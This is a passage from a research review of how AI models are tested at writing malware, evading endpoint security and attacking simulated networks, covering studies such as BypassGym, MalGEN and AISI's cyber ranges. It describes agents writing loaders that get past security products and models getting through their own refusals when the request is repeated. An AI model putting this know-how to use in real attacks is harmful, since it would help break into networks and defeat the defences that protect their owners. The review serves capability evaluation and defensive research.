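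Such a description already contains most of the design, including what the malware should do, in what order and through which parts of Windows, so the test measures how well a model turns a specification into code. This is a reasonable imitation of LAMEHUG, whose author wrote the task descriptions in advance, but it doesn't represent a novice who knows only what they want to steal well.

The team chose four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Yi-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and a fourth that it did not name because of the model's licence. In early trials, models of this kind could not write working PowerShell malware without further training, so the team fine-tuned all four on most of the dataset. It kept back 236 samples for the test, taking 15 per cent of the scripts and 10 per cent of the one-line commands. Nearly half of the test samples were single commands. Each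 model had one attempt at each description.

### Text and code quality

The scoring has three stages. In the first, the team compares the text of the generated code with the original, using three measures of shared characters, words or code fragments. One of them, CrystalBLEU, ignores fragments common in all code. DeepSeek-Coder scored highest overall. As in the 2024 study, generated code often differed considerably from the original text but behaved in much the same way.

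In the second stage, the team checked code quality by recording whether PowerShell could parse each script and whether Microsoft's checking tool, PSScriptAnalyzer, found any breach of good practice. DeepSeek-Coder did best here too, with 93.4 per cent of its scripts parsing correctly. Most parsing errors came from scripts that broke off before the end.

The results on good practice are weak evidence of whether malware works. The tool found no problems in 44.0 per cent of DeepSeek-Coder's scripts, compared with 38.9 per cent of the real ones, so real attackers evidently manage with untidy code.

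### Comparing behaviour

The third stage takes place in a sandbox called PSSandman, which runs each real sample and its generated counterpart in separate Windows virtual machines restored from the same snapshot. The machines come with the attack tools that some scripts expect, and they replay recorded keystrokes for programs that log typing. A simulated network intercepts outgoing traffic and answers download requests with dummy programs, so the scripts can continue without reaching the internet.

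While a sample runs, the machine logs the PowerShell code and events such as new processes, changed files and network connections. The team then applies 198 detection rules from Sigma, an open standard for describing suspicious patterns of events. Security researchers maintain the rules, which link patterns to ATT&CK techniques. The team removed rules that fire whenever any script starts, because they would make every pair of samples look alike.

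Each sample ends up with a set of rules that fired. If T is the set for the real sample and G the set for the generated one, the scores are:

Exact match = 1 if G and T are identical, otherwise 0

Jaccard = |G ∩ T| ÷ |G ∪ T|

Dice = 2 × |G ∩ T| ÷ (|G| + |T|)

Here |G ∩ T| is the number of rules that fired for both samples, and |G ∪ T| is the number that fired for at least one of them.

Suppose the real sample triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the generated one triggers A, B, C and E. Three rules fired for both and five fired in all, so Jaccard is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Dice is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.75. Exact match is 0 because the two sets of rules differ.

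Whether 0 or 0.75 is fairer depends on what D and E stand for. If D fires when a program sets itself to start at login and E fires when one schedules itself to run every hour, the generated sample uses a different method to stay on the machine. The difference might not matter to the attacker, but it would matter to a team trying to reproduce one particular group's procedure.

Dice is the same calculation as the F1 score that Choi and colleagues used for emulation plans. It equals 2 × Jaccard ÷ (1 + Jaccard), so Dice and Jaccard rank any set of samples in the same order. Dice is higher whenever the match is partial, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which measure each one used.

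### Reading the 84.5 per cent

The team scored the 212 test samples whose originals triggered at least one rule. DeepSeek-Coder did best, with a median Jaccard score of 84.5 per cent and an exact match in 48.4 per cent of cases. For all four models, the median number of rules that fired for the original or the model's version, but not both, was one.

| Model | Scripts that parse | Exact match | Exact match after compression |
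|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 93.4% | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86.8% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Yi-Coder | 84.7% | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| Unnamed model | 78.8% | 30.8% | 32.0% |

The median Jaccard score of 84.5 per cent is less informative than it looks. The 48.4 per cent of samples that matched exactly all score 100 per cent, so the median sample is one of the best of the imperfect matches, and the half of the samples ranked below it could have any lower score. The exact-match rate is easier to interpret, although a one-line command that triggers one or two rules is probably easier to match exactly than a long script. Pianese and colleagues don't report the two kinds of sample separately.

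The last column shows the results after the team compressed the models to run on weaker hardware, as an attacker might do to hide a model inside malware. The drop in behavioural similarity was statistically significant for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder but not for the other two. Compression cut the share of Yi-Coder's scripts that parsed from 84.7 to 68.6 per cent but barely changed its exact-match rate. DeepSeek-Coder's scripts parsed about as often as before, but its exact-match rate fell by 12.5 points. Testers who checked only parsing would have wrongly identified Yi-Coder, rather than DeepSeek-Coder, as the model that compression damaged.

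### What the rules miss

Rules detect only the behaviour that someone wrote them to detect. No rule fired for 24 of the 236 originals, so the team left those samples out. Coverage is also uneven across ATT&CK. The team lists 45 rules under Execution and 38 under Persistence, but only 12 under Discovery, 10 under Exfiltration and none under Collection. LAMEHUG's commands collected system information and copied documents, so this test might have had little to compare.

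A rule can also fire when the attack fails. Of the 198 rules, 87 watch for new processes, and a process can start and then fail. Choi and colleagues' execution check had the same weakness, so here too testers should check the attack's effects, such as whether complete copies of planted documents arrive at the simulated server.

Pianese and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would make the scores easier to interpret. Running every original twice would show how much the rules vary by chance, and so how high a perfect copy could be expected to score. Comparing each generated script with the wrong original would give a baseline score, which might be well above zero, as with AURORA's generic plans.

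The models' original training data could have included some of the test malware in nearly the same form, since three-quarters of the collected scripts had no obvious obfuscation to remove and many came from public repositories. Pianese and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the models had seen the malware before, because the team cleaned and described the scripts itself, but that seems too confident.

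The team also switched off the machine's security mechanisms, because it was imitating an attacker who already had a way to run code. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same scripts would work against active defences. The length limit excluded large modular toolkits. Within those conditions, the study is good evidence that small models can reproduce much of the visible behaviour of short PowerShell malware when given a detailed specification. The models date from 2024 and had one attempt each, so the figures are a poor guide to the most a current model could do.

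### Range of behaviour in MalGEN

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, gave their models less detailed instructions. They wrote 120 general goals, such as collecting information about a computer and sending it out. Their software asks a model to divide each goal into steps, write code for each step and combine the pieces, then packages the result as a program. Across eight small open models and two operating systems, 977 of 1,920 attempts produced a program.

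That 50.9 per cent success rate compares with 30.3 per cent when a single model had to write everything in one go. Most failures came from faulty code, missing software libraries or pieces that didn't fit together. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, produced a program in 81 per cent of attempts. These rates measure only whether the software could build a program, not whether the program achieved its goal.

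Saha and Shukla then ran the programs in a sandbox and counted the ATT&CK techniques and tactics in the analysis reports. The median program showed between 8 and 10 techniques, depending on the model, and every program covered at least three tactics. These counts measure the range of a program's behaviour, not whether it did what the goal asked, and there is no original program to compare it with. A program meant to steal documents could collect several technique labels by inspecting the computer and then crash before copying any files.

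Some of the labels may not reflect the model's work. One of the most common, Obfuscated Files or Information, could come from the packaging step, which turns readable code into a single compressed file. The study has no harmless programs packaged in the same way, so it is hard to tell how many techniques they would have shown. Techniques for C2 and exfiltration were less common, probably because the sandbox had no network. PSSandman simulates a network, which gives those techniques a chance to run.

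A clumsy program can also score higher than an effective one when techniques are counted. Malware that does one job well may use three techniques, while a program that tries everything badly may use ten. A wide range of techniques is useful for testing detection software on varied samples, which was one of Saha and Shukla's aims, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do for an attacker.

### Unit tests and very small models

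Testers don't need an original if they write a direct test of the result. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, did this for two tasks an intruder might want done after a break-in, listing the files and folders on a machine and creating a backdoor. They tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, in Python and in Lua, a less common language for which models have fewer training examples.

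Each program first had to pass checks on its syntax, its structure and the libraries it used. The software then ran it in a sandbox with unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the right result. The main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts works. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Hortea and colleagues used ten attempts. If three of the ten work, pass@1 is 30 per cent and pass@5 is 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 92 per cent.

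The right value of k depends on the attacker. Hortea and colleagues imagine malware that contains its own model and tests each program before using it, so several attempts are realistic. LAMEHUG, however, ran whatever the model returned, and pass@1 would be a fairer measure for it. The score can vary widely with k. On the Python file-listing task, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder had a pass@1 of 18.0 per cent and a pass@5 of 72.2 per cent.

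The wording of the task mattered even more. The team worded each task as a plain request, as a request that limited which libraries the program could use, and as a list of steps.

| Model and language (file listing, pass@5) | Plain request | With library limits | As a list of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, Python | 72.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, Lua | 30.0% | 5.0% | 91.1% |
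| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, Python | 81.2% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| SmolLM2 360M, Python | 53.9% | 15.0% | 0% |

With the plain request, there was no statistically significant difference between these three models in Python. With the list of steps, the largest was far ahead, and the smaller two did worse than they had with the plain request. On the backdoor task in Lua, the same change in wording took the largest model from 0 to 90.0 per cent. A failure on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the job. Pianese and colleagues' results need the same caution, because every model there received the same detailed style of description, which may have suited some better than others.

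Models below 300 million parameters never succeeded with the plain request. Feeding error messages back to a model helped mainly when it could already produce partly correct programs. Hortea and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware, and that the ones that work still need too much computing power to be widely used inside malware. They ran the experiments on a server with a powerful graphics processor, so the pass rates measure what the models can write, not whether they could run unnoticed on a victim's laptop.

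Unit tests can also misjudge a program. A working program fails the early checks if it uses an unexpected library, and one that passes may still break on a case the tests leave out. The researchers acknowledge that stricter tests could change the rates. The results also cover only two tasks, a small part of what an intruder does.

The same kind of check works for the far stronger models now available. *ORCAGen* (2026), a study of ways to deceive malware, counts a generated sample as working only if it compiles, runs and reproduces the expected malicious behaviour. The tests used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no malware because of its safety restrictions, so the researchers assessed it only on writing the defensive code.

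### Why antivirus counts are a weak measure

Many studies of generated malware also report how many antivirus engines flag each sample. They usually get the figure from VirusTotal, which scans an uploaded file with more than 70 engines. In MalGEN, 45.7 per cent of the programs were not flagged by any engine. A low count doesn't prove that a program is dangerous malware that gets past defences, because a broken or harmless program would also get a low count. Saha and Shukla warn that low detection doesn't mean the programs are benign either.

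Malware that works may be detected by many antivirus engines or by none. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware documented by experts, more than 42 engines detected every sample of one family, while some samples of another had no detections at all. Working code written by a model can also be easy to detect. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 validated programs, and a single detection rule caught all of them.

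Harmless files can have high counts too. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, applied commercial obfuscation tools to two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting routine, and several engines flagged the results as malicious. An engine may react to how a file is packed rather than to what it does. If testers have packaged or disguised generated malware, the count may therefore measure the packaging.

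The number is also unstable. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Fewer than one file in ten kept the same verdict from every engine throughout. More than half of the changes reversed the next day, so the researchers recommend submitting a file on three consecutive days and discarding brief changes. Some groups of engines also tend to give the same verdicts, so ten detections may amount to only a few independent verdicts.

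Researchers have to choose how many antivirus engines must flag a file before they count it as malicious, and this threshold can decide the result. In the Android dataset *LAMDA* (2025), raising the threshold from 4 engines to 10 removed 58 per cent of the files labelled as malware. Of 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues reviewed, 50 treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, and 104 relied on one scan.

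The count also doesn't show how a particular product would perform on a real computer. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that the service runs command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis in the desktop product. VirusTotal also says that companies often adjust their engines specially for the service. When Zhu and colleagues installed 36 of the desktop products, every one gave different results from its VirusTotal version on some of the malware. On average, the results differed for 25 per cent of the samples in one set and 29 per cent in the other.

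Uploading a sample can also change later results, because VirusTotal forwards malware that engines miss to the antivirus companies. A team that repeated MalGEN's scans today might get higher detection counts for the same files. Uploading also gives outsiders access to the generated malware, so a team should decide in its containment plan whether to allow this before the first scan. A team that still wants to report a detection count should give the date, the threshold and the number of engines that responded, and report the count separately from the rate at which the code worked.

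## Testing the code against defended machines and networks

Pianese and colleagues switched off the security software on their test machines, and a VirusTotal detection count doesn't show how an installed product would behave. To learn whether generated code gets past a defence, testers have to run it where the defence is active. They can test it against one security product on one computer, or on a whole network that someone is monitoring.

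### BypassGym's task and oracle

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a single step of an intrusion. The attacker can already start a program on a Windows computer and wants that program to open a C2 channel. The agent under test receives a finished payload from one of three public C2 frameworks and has to write a loader, the program that prepares and starts the payload. Every agent gets the same payloads and can change only the loader.

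The agent works in a container with tools for compiling Windows programs and a library of public material on evasion. Each candidate program first runs on a Windows 11 machine with no EDR. If it fails there, the agent can submit up to ten repairs. A program that works then goes to a second machine with the EDR product under test. The agent has ten rounds to produce a program that passes, and the testers restore a clean snapshot before every test.

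Without the undefended machine, a program that crashed on its own would look as if the EDR product had stopped it. Testing there first also lets the agent fix ordinary bugs before running the program against the EDR product.

On both machines, the program file must survive unpacking, and the program must still be running 10 seconds after launch. It must then make an outgoing connection within a 60-second window and still be running 10 seconds after the window ends. On the protected machine, it must also run a simple command from the C2 server, return the output, and transfer a file in each direction. This test is much stricter than those in many earlier studies, because a program that starts but can't be controlled fails.

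### Results for six security products

The main experiment used five lightweight models, six products and three payloads, with one run for each of the 90 combinations. In 71 runs (78.9 per cent), the agent produced a program that passed. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did best, passing in 17 of its 18 runs, and Qwen3.7 Plus did worst, with 10. The other three models were GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GLM-5.3 Flash. All five are cheaper and weaker than the leading models. Even so, 58 of the 71 successful runs needed only one test on the protected machine.

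Before testing any agent, Yuan and colleagues submitted each framework's default program unchanged. All three worked on the undefended machine, but the security products stopped them in 15 of 18 combinations. Like the fixed-command version of LAMEHUG suggested earlier, this baseline shows what the defence does when no model has worked on the code.

| Product | Unmodified programs stopped | Agent runs that passed | Passes that still worked weeks later |
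|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender Antivirus | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trend Micro Deep Security | 1 of 3 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Kaspersky | 3 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| Elastic | 3 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Sophos | 3 of 3 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Bitdefender | 2 of 3 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

Ten of the 71 passes came from the three combinations in which the unmodified program had already got through. Without those combinations, the agents passed 61 of 75 runs, or 81 per cent, so including them did not inflate the pass rate.

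Sometimes using the agents left the attacker worse off. One unmodified program got past Bitdefender, but only one of the five agents succeeded with the corresponding payload. One refused the task, and three used up all ten rounds without success. Their loaders may have drawn attention that the original program did not.

Refusals also explain some of the other failures. Two of the 19 failed runs ended in a refusal, and in a third GPT-6 Luna declined 97 times. The 78.9 per cent therefore reflects both willingness and ability. A single refusal did not reliably predict what a model would do when the software repeated the request. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, declined 35 times in one run and then wrote a program that passed.

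The last column of the table comes from a second test. Security products can send information about suspicious programs to their makers, who may later add a detection. To check for this, the team ran all 71 passing programs again one to four weeks later, after giving each product 24 hours to update. Sixty-two still worked. In five of the nine failures, the program disappeared or stopped running. In the other four, it kept running but made no contact with the server, which could be quiet blocking or a malfunction.

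An attacker's program would probably not go undetected for as long. The tested programs had run only in a laboratory, while security researchers have many more chances to find a copy of malware used against many companies.

### What a pass doesn't show

A program passes if the product does not stop it, even if the product raises an alert. Yuan and colleagues left alerts out of the verdict because there was no consistent way to export them all from the six products. They add that an attacker may not care about an alert if commands still run and files still move. That is a fair assumption for a small business where nobody reads the alerts. In a company with a security team, an alert could lead someone to disconnect the machine within minutes. A tester with access to one product's console could record the alerts and report two rates, one for programs that the product didn't stop and one for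 programs that it neither stopped nor flagged.

Each check lasts about 80 seconds plus the time needed to run the C2 server's short list of mild tasks. An intruder would also steal passwords or try to reach other machines, which would give the security product more to react to. The test also skips delivery, so nobody had to get the program past an email filter or persuade an employee to open it.

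Testers can't easily tell whether a product caught the loader or the payload, because the payloads are public and a product may recognise one in memory however well the loader hid it. Depending on the payload, 20 to 27 of 30 runs succeeded, and all five models failed with one payload on Bitdefender. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating such differences as a measure of skill at writing loaders. Testers could check by rerunning each loader with a harmless program in place of the payload. If the product still blocked the loader, the loader itself would be the likely cause.

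The testers' own tools can also affect the result. In some failed runs, Bitdefender traced the malicious activity back to the script that the testers used to launch and monitor programs, and deleted the script. A program launched by an employee would leave a different trail, and the product might respond differently.

A result against one product may not hold for the same maker's other products. The agents passed all 15 runs against Windows Defender Antivirus, the protection built into Windows, but this is little evidence of how they would do against Microsoft's separate EDR service for businesses.

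The products are also getting harder to use as a fixed standard. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, describe leading commercial EDR products as black-box systems in which AI components work alongside the customer's own rules and increasingly replace them. A snapshot restores the test computer but not the vendor's online service, so the same program could pass one month and fail the next without any change to the model that wrote it. Each result should therefore include the product's version, its settings and the test date.

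### Supplied knowledge and feedback

The library that the agents received contains 37 techniques, three complete reference projects and six templates. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the 18 runs without it for two of the models, DeepSeek's passes fell from 17 to 13 and GLM's from 15 to 9. The agents could still rely on their training and, if their scaffold allowed it, search the web, so the comparison measures the value of having a sorted collection.

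Much of the success appears to come from reuse. Fifty of the 71 passing programs used the same basic approach, and DeepSeek and GLM nearly always started with it, following a route in the supplied material. Both models needed fewer rounds on average when the library's explanatory notes were removed and its code was left in, which suggests that most of the library's benefit came from the working code.

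Because the agents had a library of public material, the result is weak evidence that light models can invent ways past a security product, but better evidence that they can adapt known methods to a new target. Attackers can collect the same material, but they would have to find it, remove duplicates and sort it by purpose, which the agents did not have to do. The 22 passes in 36 runs without the library are closer to what an attacker would get from the model and its tools alone.

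The team also varied what the agents learned after a failure on the protected machine.

| Feedback | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None: only the first test counts | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Pass or fail | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Which checks the program failed | 15 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Agents gained four extra passes in 36 runs when they received detailed feedback, and none when they learned only whether they had passed or failed. The last row could not have been lower than the first, because both cover the same runs and the first row counts only the passes up to the first verdict. The middle row is more informative, because those agents could also try again and ended up with no more passes. This makes sense, since an agent that sees only "fail" doesn't learn whether the product deleted the file, stopped the program or blocked its connection. With so few runs, though,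 chance could account for much of the difference.

An attacker gets feedback like this only by running a copy of the victim's security product. GTG-20006, the espionage group whose agents kept rebuilding its malware until it went undetected, appears to have had something similar. BypassGym therefore imitates that group more closely than it does LAMEHUG, which could not revise anything.

Other changes to the agents mattered less. Across three scaffolds, each model's passes varied by at most one run in 18, although the number of repairs could vary a lot. GLM needed 212 repairs on the undefended machine with one scaffold and 11 with another. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased GLM's passes from 11 to 14, but more effort did not help DeepSeek.

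### The Last Ones, a range without defenders

An intruder who has a program running on one computer still has to carry out most of the attack. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test those remaining stages. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full control. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

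AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so its score depended partly on the budget.

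By mid-May, Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, after failing it in April when it got stuck in the office part of the network.

Counting steps gives partial credit and shows where a model stalls, but not why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The model could have lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Cost also matters when attackers can run a model themselves. An attempt using the full 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

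The Last Ones had no defensive software and nobody defending it, and its scoring did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore did not claim to know whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and planned new ones with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

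### Zero Energy, a range with defences but no responders

AISI has since carried out part of that plan. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents its hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

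| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted in advance, 32 steps | None planted |
| Automatic defences | None | Endpoint protection, protected internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
| Anyone responding to alerts | No | No |
| Best published result | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it, and were told only to gain control of the research part. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and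 cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the range, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

A range without a planted route tests whether a model can find its own way in, which emulation plans can't test. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model behave this way in its earlier ranges. However, the testers have no list of steps for measuring partial success or comparing the attack with a known group's.

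The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide might all improve it. It doesn't describe the odds against a real company, because several conditions made the range easier:

- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulated machines.
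- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
- AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards.

Because of the router mistake, the models started as if they had already broken in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test one starting point inside the network and one outside it. AISI ran all the tests without internet access, unlike the July evaluation in which an agent attacked a real software project.

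The biggest gap in the test is that it had no security team. A 15-hour run would give a team most of a day to notice something, and Zero Energy doesn't show whether one would. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The statements are compatible because the second is about ordinary companies, many of which are less secure than the range.

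### CyScenarioBench and reacting defences

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench so that the environment would react to the attacker. It studies a real incident, extracts the attacker's decisions and the constraints on them, and turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree, with monitoring tools that respond to the model's actions. Simulated employees, some more security-conscious than others, respond when the model tries to deceive them.

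The scenarios can test a single skill, one branch of the tree or a full campaign with several possible routes. The benchmark also records how a model fails, for example by choosing a bad branch or by planning from a step that could not have happened. This is adversary emulation in a loose sense, because the scenarios keep the kind of decisions that a real attacker faced but don't require the model to make the same choices.

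Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for current models. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59 per cent, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. On Irregular's separate tasks in evading defences, the two models were almost level, at 52 and 51 per cent. The newer model therefore seems better at finding weaknesses and linking steps together, but not noticeably better at evading security software, at least on those tasks.

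Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not conflict with the Zero Energy result, because the targets were different. Irregular meant various individual products, including current software and hardware with no planted weakness, while AISI built a network of older software with one of its protections turned off. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, so a report should list the defences that were running.

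Irregular keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning them in training but also prevents outsiders from checking how often the monitoring tools interfered or what triggered them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is an open benchmark with networks of several machines. Some agents altered their payloads to get past the defences on individual machines. A run succeeds if the evidence shows that the agent compromised its target, so the benchmark has no separate pass rate for getting past the defences.

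### Playing a named group against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded much less often when AI agents defended the network. They succeeded in 41 to 100 per cent of cases on undefended ranges, depending on the range, and in 0 to 55 per cent when the same kinds of network were defended.

Some of the same researchers then asked whether an attacking model could imitate a particular group under these conditions. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play five groups, three of them Russian (APT28, APT29 and Sandworm), one Chinese (APT41) and one North Korean (Lazarus Group). The attacker's model and tools stayed the same throughout. The team changed only the instructions, which they wrote from ATT&CK's page on each group.

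The attackers faced an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start to change passwords, tighten settings and clean up traces of earlier break-ins. Each session then ran for about five and a half hours. The team tested each of the five groups on two ranges against two defending models, Opus 4.6 and the much smaller alias2-mini, for a total of 20 experiments.

In the enterprise range, a company network of about 20 machines, the attackers won all 10 experiments by the team's count and took over between 2 and 12 machines. In the military range, which had about 15 machines belonging to two separate organisations, the defenders won or drew all 10.

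The count is less clear than it looks. The team's rule for a compromise required control of the whole Windows domain or at least three machines. In one enterprise experiment, the attacker imitating Sandworm took only two firewalls, yet the team counted this as a win for the attacker. In a military experiment, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session ended, and the team counted this as a successful defence.

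Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided the outcome, but their two ranges can't isolate its effect. The military range kept its parts well separated, but the enterprise range also differed in containing ready-made passwords that the attackers could find. The defending model mattered too. On the enterprise range, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was.

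The defenders sometimes weakened their own defence. One of their scripts left a readable password on a workstation, which the attacker found and used. In another experiment, the defender locked itself out. Detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours, and in three experiments the defender never noticed the attack.

### How closely the behaviour matched each group

To measure fidelity, the team compared the techniques each attacker used on the enterprise range with ATT&CK's profile of the group it was emulating. They scored the match by precision, as in the tests of emulation plans.

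| Group | Techniques observed | Also in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

These figures are a poor guide to how much of a group's behaviour the model left out, and the omissions were important. No attacker broke in through targeted phishing, built custom malware, encrypted its C2 channel or covered its tracks, although several of these groups are known for such methods. On the military range, where the attackers rarely got far, they used only 4 to 8 per cent of the profile techniques that the range could test.

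The model's instructions also came from the same source as the answer key. An agent that read a list of a group's favourite techniques and used some of them would score well without understanding how the group works. BypassGym raises a similar doubt because its testers supplied much of what the agents used. The group's profile also included techniques linked to it only through its software, which made the list longer and a match more likely.

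The attackers' behaviour overlapped a great deal. All five began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. In 8 of the 10 enterprise experiments, they took over the same piece of the defenders' software and used it against them, although none of the profiles describes this. The groups differed only later in the attack, when the agents had enough access to choose between methods.

Because of that overlap, precision against a group's profile isn't enough to show that the model imitated that group. As with AURORA's plans, the score needs a baseline. The team could get one by scoring every run against all five profiles. If the run meant to imitate APT28 matched APT29's profile just as well, the 71 per cent would mostly measure what intruders have in common.

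Balassone and colleagues argue more broadly that an individual with a capable model could now pass for a state-backed group, which would undermine the practice of identifying attackers by their TTPs. The overlap gives some support to the weaker claim that early steps reveal little about who is attacking. The stronger claim needs a test that the study doesn't include, in which analysts try to name the group without knowing the source of the logs. Analysts can also use evidence that the experiment left out, such as an attacker's malware, choice of victims and rented servers.

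The researchers used the same model family that carried out the attacks to label the techniques in the logs, and then had a person check the labels. That check is important because a model that knows which group to expect may find that group's techniques in ambiguous evidence. Hiding the group's name from both the model and the person would be safer.

A team that needs fidelity to one attacker could also test the model on a campaign it has not seen. The team could write the instructions only from reports on a group's older campaigns, then score the run against a later campaign that took place after the model's training data ends. A match would suggest that the model had captured something about how the group works, although one campaign might differ from the last for reasons that no model could predict.

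## Testing whether a model recognises malicious code

A model that works as an analyst may face at least four tasks, and it may do one well and another badly.

| Task | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict on a file | Source code, a sandbox log, or the file and analysis tools | The verdict matches the testers' label |
| Explain what the file does | A sandbox log, or a compiled program and tools | The right answers about its behaviour, or a tool that undoes it |
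| Map the behaviour to ATT&CK or a similar list | Source code, logs or a threat report | The same techniques that experts found |
| Find a malicious change in a legitimate program | A compiled program and tools | The location of the change |

Source code is the easiest material, because it keeps the programmer's own names and comments. A compiled program contains only machine instructions. To reverse engineer it (work out what it does), analysts use a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code without most of the original names. A sandbox log lists what a program did during one run, such as changing files. Malware can leave a harmless-looking log by stopping when it detects an analysis machine. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

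### Malicious packages

Many of the verdict tests use npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages. Attackers publish malicious packages there or take over legitimate ones. Early scores were high. According to the *MOLOT System Card* (2026), a system that Zahan and colleagues built around a language model reached 99 per cent precision and an F1 of 97 per cent on 5,115 npm packages.

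Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. They gave 13 models the source code of 10 malicious and 93 benign files and asked whether each file was malicious, using five prompting methods and up to three randomness settings. Average F1 ranged from 40 per cent for a small Gemma model to 99 per cent for GPT-4.1. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51 per cent of the set-ups more than half of the files they flagged were benign.

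Small changes to the set-up had large effects. The average F1 fell from 74 to 23 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. (A model that called all 103 files malicious would score about 18 per cent.) With one prompting method, Qwen-3 Coder went from 0 to 100 per cent when the team changed only the randomness setting.

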